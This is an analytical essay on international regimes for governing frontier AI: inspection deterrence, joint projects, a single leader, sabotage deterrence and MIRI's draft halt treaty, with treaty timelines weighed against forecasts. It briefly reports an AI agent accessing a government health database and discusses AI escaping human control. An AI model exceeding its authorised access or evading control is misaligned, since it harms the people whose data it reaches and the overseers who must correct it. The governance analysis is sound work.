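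Other research suggests that inspections themselves require trust. Ding, whose work Hatz reviews, studied American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. For the more complex technologies, sharing information required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. An AI treaty would face the same problem, because a government will not install a monitoring device that it suspects contains a hidden transmitter.

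Trust therefore matters most while the two sides are building the system. Once they have installed devices that both have examined, deterrence can do more of the work. How much detection it needs depends on what a cheat stands to gain. If G is the gain from cheating undetected and L is the loss if inspectors catch the cheat, cheating does not pay when:

P > G / (G + L)

If the gain and the loss are equal, P has to exceed 50%, and four inspections are enough if each has a 20% chance of catching the cheat. If the gain is nine times the loss, P has to exceed 90%, which takes eleven such inspections. A government that expects superintelligence to bring it lasting military dominance may value the gain so highly that no realistic inspection system would deter it. The formula also assumes that inspectors catch the cheat before it has the forbidden model. If they catch it later, it may keep the gain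 even after suffering the penalty.

Harack and colleagues add that states cooperate more readily when they expect to deal with each other repeatedly, because each can punish the other later. That threat weakens if one side believes winning the race would end the competition for good.

Penalties for cheating are hard to raise when the cheater is a great power. The United States and China can each veto any Security Council resolution against them, and both can survive sanctions. The most credible threat either can make against the other is to abandon the limits too. This is a strong deterrent only if the would-be cheater values its rival's restraint more than its own head start.

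## One joint project, one leading power, or mutual deterrence

Three other regimes limit who may build the most capable AI, instead of relying on inspections of many developers. Governments could pool their efforts in one joint project, a single country or alliance could seek a lasting lead, or rivals could threaten to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Most supporters of these ideas expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially any job a person can, and think superintelligence may follow soon after.

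### A joint international project

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed one secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Member governments would ban large training runs everywhere else and require cloud companies to block them. The suggested limit was 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, so today the ban would affect many more organisations than just the frontier laboratories.

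The consortium would start with models about as capable as the best existing ones and make them safer before making them more powerful. If its scientists could not show that a model was safe, they would stop and wait for new evidence. *Taking control* (2023) makes a similar proposal, in which development could go further once world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe. For security, the computers would have no internet connection, and staff would accept lifestyle monitoring and could go to prison for leaking secrets.

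People often compare such a project to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or to ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that 35 nations are building in France. ITER needs no ban on rivals because it is too expensive and complex for any one country to copy. In AI, however, several companies already build frontier models with their own money, so a CERN for AI would be just one more competitor unless rivals were banned. MAGIC would therefore have to both conduct joint research and enforce restrictions, which LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals, treats as the work of separate kinds of institution.

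Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) favors a project modeled on Intelsat, the consortium that countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more existing AI companies and fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. China could join later but not as a founder, because Forethought presumes the United States would not accept that.

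A more recent plan would put most of the world's frontier computing power, including the chips that run finished models, under an international organisation. The three designs differ on ownership and control.

| Design | Who trains the largest models | Who owns the results | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | One facility, or a few linked laboratories | Members share the benefits | The consortium, under rules still to be written |
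| Intelsat model | Companies under contract | Shareholders: 52% United States, 15% other founders, 33% others | Leaders of the founding countries, who all have access to off-switches |
| Compute organisation | Facilities under its supervision | Members share the technology | The organisation, or perhaps 30% of members acting together |

Under the Intelsat model, the United States could take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could veto these, because the other members could not reach two-thirds without it. Companies could buy equity but not vote. If they bought all of the 23% on sale and only countries' shares counted, the American share of the votes would rise to 68%. The United States would then meet the two-thirds threshold by itself, and only the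 need for six founders to agree would keep it from making major decisions alone.

The off-switches are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project, but half of the data centres would be in the United States, where the government could try to disable the switches. Forethought therefore also proposes encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock them. This protects stored weights better than it protects a model that is already running.

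The compute organisation would make it easier to stop a project. In a body of 40 members, 12 could switch off a dangerous project even if the rest wanted to shield it. The same 12 could also hold up a safe project to win concessions on something else.

A joint project works only if every country able to build frontier models joins, agrees to stop, or cannot get enough chips. A second project could overtake MAGIC, since Hausenloy and colleagues accept that safer designs may be slower and less capable. The Intelsat model relies on being bigger than its rivals. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, as in the earlier example, a training run three times larger than a rival's gives a lead of about one year, and one ten times larger gives about two.

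Forethought would also reward countries for not training frontier models. They would get cheap AI access, a promise that AI won't be used against their sovereignty, and a share of 10% of the equity. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among countries and half by population. China, with about a sixth of the world's people, would get roughly 1% of the project. That is very little for giving up an independent frontier industry, so the promise about sovereignty would have to be the main incentive.

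### One country or alliance in the lead

An American project, alone or with allies, would need less agreement. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies as one of four possible institutions for frontier AI. An American project would differ from the Intelsat model only in degree, since the United States would hold a majority under that model too.

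Supporters of seeking a lead believe that somebody will build superintelligence, and they think it very important that a democracy does so before China. Their strategy does not require inspectors in Chinese data centres. A country far ahead could also pause for several months to fix a safety problem without losing its lead. Later, it could offer the technology to countries that accept limits and use its power against those that refuse.

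*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes the extreme form of such a lead, a "decisive strategic advantage", as the ability to get one's preferred outcome in every area of power and keep that position indefinitely. Today's lead is much smaller, about eight months by CAISI's estimate. But if AI made the leader's research ten times faster, the leader would make 80 months of progress at today's pace in that time.

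In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney give several reasons to doubt that a lead would turn into domination. Progress may never jump suddenly, China could probably steal a model's weights, and rivals might protect their nuclear forces well enough to keep deterring an attack. Theft seems the most damaging to the strategy of seeking a lead, because a faster leader also produces more valuable weights to steal.

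Other countries would react long before anyone knew whether domination was possible. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that their governments may fear for their survival while that technical question is still open. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Katzke and Futerman argue that racing raises the risks of war and loss of control so much that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy.

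*Are we Doomed?* also allows for a "safe loss", in which the rival wins but the loser comes to no harm. A government that expected a safe loss would have little reason to race or attack, so a believable American promise of restraint would help a lot. But China would also have to believe that every future president would keep that promise.

A lead is also useless if the project loses control of its own AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the country in second place would then suffer the full damage too. A single project has fewer competitors, and so less pressure to cut corners, but it also has fewer outsiders who might notice a mistake. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI's own monitoring caught it. A secret national project might not have had that outside warning.

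The single-leader strategy therefore needs a long lead, very good security, an AI that the leader can control, and rivals who will not attack. If a second project catches up, the leader can bargain, attack or speed up. Speeding up is the easiest politically, but it uses up the time for safety work that was supposed to justify the lead.

### Concentrated power

Governments normally depend on soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI could replace these people, whoever controlled the AI could ignore them. The people in control might be a president, a company's executives or a small group with access to the model weights. They could also order their AI systems to build only successors that keep the same people in charge, which would make their control very hard to reverse.

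Forethought thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to end in autocracy than a single country, because each member would fear domination by the others and demand checks. Few democratic leaders want to become autocrats, so the typical member of a coalition is also safer than one leader picked at random. This seems right, but an American majority weakens the effect, and Forethought still lists concentrated power among its main doubts about a joint project. Well-regulated private companies, by contrast, would at least have competitors.

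The safeguards have drawbacks, since each additional government with part of the key gives spies another target and each additional vote delays urgent decisions. Deterrence avoids a global monopoly because several powers remain, but it does not stop one person or party from using AI to take control within any of them.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Ideally, the threat of sabotage keeps each side from pursuing the most dangerous projects, so nobody carries it out. Their strategy also includes keeping AI away from terrorists and staying competitive, but deterrence has drawn most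 of the criticism.

MAIM requires rivals to detect a dangerous project in time to stop it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give the example of a red line against a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI with full autonomy. They say that in most projections this process takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough for rivals to react. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that the process could move too fast for that, and that a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. The problem of small steps is no longer hypothetical, because Anthropic already uses frontier models to improve later ones.

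AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that counting chips and data centres can miss better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 partly because it needed much less infrastructure than they expected. A government might also mistake a harmless purchase of chips for a rush to build superintelligence. A 5% chance each year of an attack based on a false alarm would compound to 23% over five years. However, knowing too much about a rival's progress can also lead competitors to neglect safety, according to work by Armstrong and colleagues described in *Are we Doomed?*.

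Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines need not be exact. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying where the limit is, and no rival has tested it. Hendrycks and Khoja would add talks and inspections to make the lines clearer over time. MIRI considers this circular, because the threat is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections nobody knows when to carry out the threat.

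The projects must also stay vulnerable to sabotage. Frontier data centres are large and hard to hide, their supply chains are fragile, and Hendrycks and Khoja consider security at most laboratories lax. Analysts disagree over how much sabotage would achieve. MIRI expects it to delay a project rather than stop it, and notes that the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have. A four-month training run that lost 11% of its chips would take about two weeks longer. In the war games MIRI describes, the two sides sabotaged each other and both continued their projects.

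*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to deterrence but also predicts that it would slow progress rather than stop it permanently. If projects became very resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. The MAIM proposal therefore calls for states to avoid hardening their projects and to build data centres far from cities. A government would have to leave its most valuable industry exposed on purpose, and private owners would surely object.

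The threat also has to be believable. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that a state loses about as much by halting its AI project as by having a rival sabotage it. If so, the extra loss L in the earlier formula, P > G / (G + L), is close to zero, and the threat deters only if sabotage is almost certain to succeed. An attacker could raise L by threatening other targets, but that brings the two sides closer to war. Wildeford and Delaney add that the attacker may itself be deterred, since the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to some cyberattacks.

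Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on defence, which slows it down, and has a reason to choose less provocative methods. This is a reasonable defence of threats as a way to slow development, but it is a much weaker claim than that no state would dare to try building superintelligence.

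Finally, escalation has to stay under control. MAIM proposes a ladder from covert interference through open cyberattacks to physical strikes, with chances to back down at each step. Rehman and colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" instead. *Strategic Preemption* shows why nuclear deterrence was steadier. A nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

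Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of the attempt. Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. If π is 90%, a prize of about 12 is enough to justify the strike, but if π is 10%, the prize has to exceed 910. Well-protected missiles keep π low, so waiting is safe. In a race to AGI, waiting is dangerous because the loser may have nothing left to retaliate with.

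Hendrycks and Khoja reject the comparison because MAIM depends on stopping a project before it succeeds, not on retaliating afterwards. They also argue that the race itself creates the risk of war, with or without MAIM. That is partly true, but a doctrine of attacking early could still make leaders quicker to act on a false alarm.

Unlike the other two regimes, deterrence assumes a second project from the start. A hidden project can weaken it, and so can having too many projects. Two powers have only each other to watch, but among five there are ten pairs in which suspicion can arise. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals.

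### Resilience or earlier red lines

Some critics of MAIM would drop its threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, while each keeps up technically and strengthens its defences. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) put surviving the transition ahead of winning the race. Both approaches favour AI infrastructure that can withstand attack, whereas MAIM requires it to remain vulnerable.

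Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance lets one country dominate. Early in 2026 Mazarr expected a series of smaller dangers, including models causing harm on their own, possibly within months. The incidents of that summer fit the prediction, but they do not rule out a sudden jump in capability later. Resilience would also do little to slow a project about to lose control of its AI.

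MIRI draws the opposite lesson from MAIM's weaknesses and would move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could see those steps more easily and would have more time to respond. But the threat would then prevent all advanced AI development, instead of only stopping one side from getting too far ahead, and some of the benefits would be lost.

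## An agreed halt

A halt is the most restrictive of the six regimes and could last for a fixed or open-ended period. The most detailed draft agreement for one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. In November 2025 its technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains 15 articles, each with a commentary. The team does not expect governments to sign it soon and offers it as an end goal.

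### What the draft agreement forbids

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must report the run in advance, show inspectors the code and data, and use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must each approve the run in writing. Runs below 10^22 need no permission. People can keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded the limit by mid-2025, but nobody can train those models further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

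Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a declared, monitored site. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. If inspectors could not tell what a site's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, allow training to be spread across unmonitored sites, or produce better AI chips. Member countries could not fund, teach or publish research on its banned list. Specialised work, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, could continue as long as it did not advance general abilities. To enforce these rules, the United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors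 in high-risk organisations. MIRI's team estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to track. Its precedent for offering them other work is an international centre set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

The United States and China, which could add other members later, would run the agreement through an Executive Council that acts only when all its members agree. A technical body would manage the details, and its director could change the limits for 30 days in an emergency. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a 15-seat council that decided most matters by majority vote. The newer arrangement is probably easier for the two powers to accept, but it lets either of them veto a surprise inspection of its own territory.

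### What the limit means in practice

The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit.

MIRI's team assumes that an H100 working at half its top speed, with numbers in a compact 8-bit format, performs about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. That is roughly two and a half times the speed in the earlier examples. A run at the limit then takes:

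10^24 / (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 1.01 × 10^9 chip-seconds ≈ 281,000 chip-hours

A thousand chips would finish the run in 11.7 days. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost at around a million dollars, based on October 2025 rental prices for the B200, a newer and faster Nvidia chip. At the same rate, a run at the monitoring threshold would cost about $10,000, and one of 10^26 FLOP about $100 million.

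The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would need, and when MIRI's team expects governments to have registered all clusters above each size.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registration complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
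| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

A low limit forces inspectors to look for much smaller sites. If the ban began at 10^26 FLOP, a forbidden four-month run would need nearly 10,000 chips, which draw about 7 megawatts, and intelligence agencies can probably find a site of that size. At 10^24 FLOP, a four-month run would need only about 100 chips, which draw 70 kilowatts and fit into a few server racks. MIRI's team expects clusters smaller than that to be quite difficult to find, and concedes that governments probably cannot reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips.

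If governments found 99% of the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026, they would still miss 150,000, enough for 1,500 clusters of 100. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to bring every covered cluster under monitoring, but according to the appendix, the smallest are expected to take two years. A cluster of 900 chips that stayed hidden for the first 100 days could perform nearly eight times the permitted number of operations in that time.

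MIRI's team accepts these difficulties because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous AI. The team compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. It also expected that any agreement would take one or two years to come into effect, and that better methods would make a training run of 10^24 FLOP more powerful in that time.

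### Outsiders and countries that leave

A halt by the United States alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, according to *An International Agreement*. If both countries halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, it would probably gain a couple of years. The draft therefore puts heavy pressure on countries that stay out. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them, and could then impose sanctions and visa bans.

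As a last resort, a member could take "protective actions" against anyone it credibly believed to be building superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger had passed, and the council would review the attack. Members promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, but outsiders make no such promise, and one with nuclear weapons might retaliate. The threat of attack is therefore most believable against weak countries, which chip controls would hold back anyway.

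Before leaving, a member would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. MIRI's team acknowledges that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. For countries worried that a member might do the same, the team suggests stronger safeguards, such as off-switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's chips.

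### The six stages

An appendix to the draft describes how governments might get there:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips and research.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems every year, and warn each other of large training runs.
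3. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them on each other.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments and researchers use the time to work on AI safety, misuse, unemployment and concentrated power.
6. Countries build superintelligence using the solutions they have found.

MIRI's team presents this as one hypothetical route and does not recommend it over others. The early stages would be useful even if the two countries never agreed on a ban, since a government that knows about a rival's training run in advance is less likely to mistake it for something worse. But the stages have no dates, and delay makes the final agreement harder to enforce because chips spread and models improve.

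The conference version of *An International Agreement*, published in July 2026, still states that the political will does not exist. MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to the draft from May 2026, says it can appear suddenly, for instance after a near miss or a surge of public support.

### An earlier cap and narrower bans

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed the same ban above 10^24 FLOP, with regulation from 10^21. That treaty would also forbid anyone to possess or use a model above the cap, so governments would have to shut down services that people already rely on. Countries would report their own chips, and later negotiations would create the agency that checks them.

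The largest difference concerns research, which the 2023 treaty leaves unrestricted. Its members would meet at least once a year to review the cap, expecting to have to lower it as methods improve. This could not work for long, because if the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, the cap has to fall equally fast. After a little over six years it would reach 10^21 FLOP, an amount of computation that a single chip can perform within a month. MIRI's team restricts research so that the rules do not end up covering ordinary people's computers.

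Other proposals would halt only recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves AI. RSI would be an obvious candidate for the international red lines that campaigners want governments to agree on by the end of 2026. In November, the US congressman Greg Casar posted "Ban RSI". The day before, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Casar wants a "skinny bill" on RSI in the new Congress and hopes that some Republicans will support it.

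A narrow ban on using AI models for AI research would leave most training alone and target the process most likely to produce a sudden jump in capability, but it would be hard to police. Inspectors can add up the operations in a training run, but a model writing code for AI research looks much like a model writing code for anything else. MIRI's team considers it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one is not doing forbidden research.

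The ban's scope is also hard to define. Asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the broader Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September. The bill would pause advanced AI development, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and outlaw any system with one of six "precursor" traits. Del Schlangen, writing in Reason, objects that by the sponsors' own description, today's models already have the first of these traits, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The bill mentions recursive self-improvement once, without defining it, yet its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

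This is a fair criticism of the drafting, though some supporters of a halt may well want it to cover today's most advanced models. A narrow ban would be easier to enforce if it regulated something an inspector could observe, for example by requiring a named person to approve every large experiment.

### Costs and objections

MIRI's team admits that its plan gives up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, and would cost industry and financial markets money. Inspections could also leak secrets. The team still considers the plan better than a race to superintelligence.

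The longer the halt lasted, the more benefits would be lost, and the team thinks it might have to last for decades. Better AI could speed up medicine and make many people richer, so delaying it would do harm. The draft reduces this harm by keeping existing models in use and letting the technical body exempt safe activities, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, from the training limits. But specialised systems may not make up for the lost progress in general ones.

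Whether a halt is worth its drawbacks depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. The team regards a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents, drawn from top AI conferences, saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and believes licensing could lower it further would have good reason to reject a halt.

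Progress below the cap could also undo the halt. If the compute needed for training keeps falling at the rate assumed above, a run of 10^24 FLOP will match one of today's 10^26 FLOP runs in about four years. Single discoveries can speed this up. The team cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

The research restrictions are meant to prevent this. The technical body would also test newly trained models and lower the limits if the models proved too capable. The restrictions would probably slow open research considerably, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, but they would do less to stop a few people working privately.

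They may do even less to stop AI systems. The draft lets existing models keep running, partly because in August 2025 those models were not obviously able to do much AI research. METR's estimate suggests this is no longer safe to assume. The team foresaw the problem and wrote that once models can do such research, governments must control their use as well as their training, which requires more invasive monitoring. An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore need stricter rules than the published draft.

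A secret project might escape detection. The draft supplements the inspection methods already described with measures such as asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. A small hidden project would also be slow, because 1,000 H100s would need more than three years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. But a halt makes cheating more rewarding, because the cheat's lead grows every month while everyone else has stopped. MIRI's team acknowledges that leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating the risk of a covert project and leaving the agreement so they can build superintelligence themselves.

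The worry about surveillance under chip controls applies more strongly to a halt, because governments would track AI researchers as well as chips. The team replies that the present course is more dangerous, because superintelligence would probably leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. It also proposes narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several governments. The reply is strong if superintelligence is close, but weaker if it is decades away, because people would then live under surveillance long before the danger was near.

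Critics also complain that the halt has no clear exit. The team suggests several conditions for lifting it:

- researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years, and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous models
- one globally monitored project is ready to continue development cautiously

Leaders could add other conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. None of this is in the treaty articles, which have no expiry date and provide only for a review conference every three years. Every council member would have to consent to any change, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place indefinitely. The 2023 treaty is even vaguer and lets its future agency lift the cap once the agency has "compelling evidence" that it can build such systems safely.

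Defenders can reasonably answer that nobody knows enough today to write a precise test. More troubling, the halt could delay its own end, because safety researchers may need to study more capable models than it allows. The technical body could permit larger training runs for safety evaluations, but doing so often would let capabilities start to advance again.

Finally, AI might advance suddenly when the limits lift. Suppose a treaty banned only large training runs for five years. If the world's computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be almost 100 times as large by the end of the halt. If methods also kept improving threefold a year, each operation would be 243 times as effective, and effective computing power would grow about 24,000-fold in total.

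The draft addresses both causes. It restricts research into better chips and training methods, and it lets the council cap annual chip production so that new chips mostly replace old ones. The council could also raise the limit gradually. With a tenfold increase each year, going from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP would take three years, with time to test the new models at each step.

None of this would help much if the agreement collapsed suddenly. At the speed MIRI's team assumes, a data centre with the computing power of 300,000 H100s, the size of the largest in June 2025, could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 39 days. The team considered a stricter plan to dismantle the chips and their supply chain, which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. It chose instead to keep the chips for their benefits and to rely on inspectors and the threat of force to prevent a breakout.

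### Who supports a halt

More than 70 British MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September 2026 to ask for a ban on superintelligence. They came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. They backed Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. They also asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The government said it does not support the bill, which is therefore unlikely to pass.

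The American bill has prominent sponsors too, and Sanders calls AI "an existential threat to humanity". *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the British and American bills to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control. Andrea Miotti, who wrote the 2023 treaty, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should not wait for another warning shot. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute was more guarded in *Statement* (2026), welcoming world leaders' calls at the UN for pacing and coordination in the AI race but saying that the urgency of the situation demands practical solutions.

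Opponents disagree about what to do instead. Townhall's *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) favours regulation and better security, while Schlangen mainly objects that the American bill punishes developers for what their systems might do rather than for harm they have caused. OpenAI and Anthropic would pause only if rivals in several countries verifiably did the same. A ban by Britain or the United States alone would not meet that condition, but an agreement like MIRI's might.

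## How the time available changes the choice

Even if a halt had enough political support tomorrow, governments would still need time to negotiate it, ratify it and locate the chips. The other regimes also take time to set up, some much less than others.

### Three dates and a timing test

Debates about AI deadlines often confuse when a dangerous capability will arrive, when governments have promised to reach a deal, and when the rules will start to apply. On 23 November 2026, for example, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). If they succeed, they will have a text by November 2027, but it might not bind anyone until years later, and AI could become dangerous well before or after that.

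A regime helps in time only if:

N + R + V < A

N is the time needed to negotiate the agreement, R the time to ratify it, V the time to build verification and A the time until the dangerous capability arrives. The sum assumes that governments finish each step before starting the next. If engineers start work on verification when the talks open, the condition is easier to meet:

max(N + R, V) < A

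Some regimes avoid most of these steps. Pledges need no ratification, and deterrence by sabotage needs no agreement. National licensing needs a law instead of ratification, then a start-up period, which for most of the SAFE AI Act would be 18 months. An export rule can take effect the day a government publishes it, although tamper-resistant meters in chips are unlikely to be in wide use before 2032. A halt and a treaty with inspections both need every step.

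The value of A depends on the danger, and for cyberattacks by AI agents it is already zero. The break-in at Hugging Face is one example. Australia's prime minister also disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A late regime can still do some good, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did by overseeing the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of existing weapons. But a late regime may be worthless if the danger is that humans permanently lose control of AI.

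### How long treaties have taken

Past treaties give a rough idea of N and R. The table counts from the start of serious negotiations, then applies each treaty's pace to AI talks that begin in January 2027.

| Treaty | Talks began | Opened for signature | In force | Total | AI treaty in force at this pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 25 months | February 2029 |
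| Ottawa mine ban | October 1996 | December 1997 | March 1999 | 29 months | June 2029 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 55 months | August 2031 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 17 years | 2044 |

The starting dates are debatable. The UN General Assembly called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961, and counting from then would add almost four years to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's total. The Montreal Protocol built on a framework convention that governments signed in 1985. The table also leaves out slower efforts, such as the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014 and had produced no treaty after ten years.

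Both fast treaties had advantages that an AI treaty would lack. The Montreal Protocol covered a few chemicals made by a small number of companies, which could develop substitutes. The mine ban moved quickly partly because the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and it relies mainly on members' own reports. The Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspections of private industry come closest to what AI would need, took by far the longest. Strict verification therefore seems to lengthen both the negotiations and the work that follows.

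Suppose verification for AI takes three years to build, consistent with Harack and colleagues' estimate of a few years of serious effort. At the Montreal Protocol's pace, a government that finished each step before starting the next would need 61 months, until February 2032. If engineers started work when the talks began, everything would be ready after 36 months, in January 2030. Governments can start the engineering without a treaty, and doing so early would save more than two years.

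### Forecasts of different things

The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) in April and May 2026 and published the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters gave an 80% probability that AI will reach a very demanding milestone this century, beating 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

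The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects much faster progress. Earlier in 2026 Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but changed this view after rapid advances in mathematics, as Patel explained in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). The researcher Ege Erdil gave later dates in a debate that Patel published on 27 November. Erdil also estimated the chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI ever faster.

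| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | 20% chance before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Superforecasters | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if this century |
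| Experts | The same | Median 2050, if this century |

The forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones. AI could outdo the best AI researchers and still be worse than a good lawyer or head teacher, and a single lagging occupation would delay the date that the institute asked about. The earlier milestones matter more for control regimes, because AI that excels at research or hacking is dangerous even if it does other jobs poorly. Forecasters also disagree about the pace of progress.

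A treaty negotiated as fast as the Montreal Protocol would enter into force at about the time Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers. One that took as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would enter into force after both of Patel's dates but well before Erdil's median. One that took as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention would be in time only for the 2047 and 2050 dates. Erdil's estimates also show why a median is a poor planning date. Erdil expects full automation in 2040 but still sees a one-in-five chance that a regime starting in 2029 would come after an intelligence explosion.

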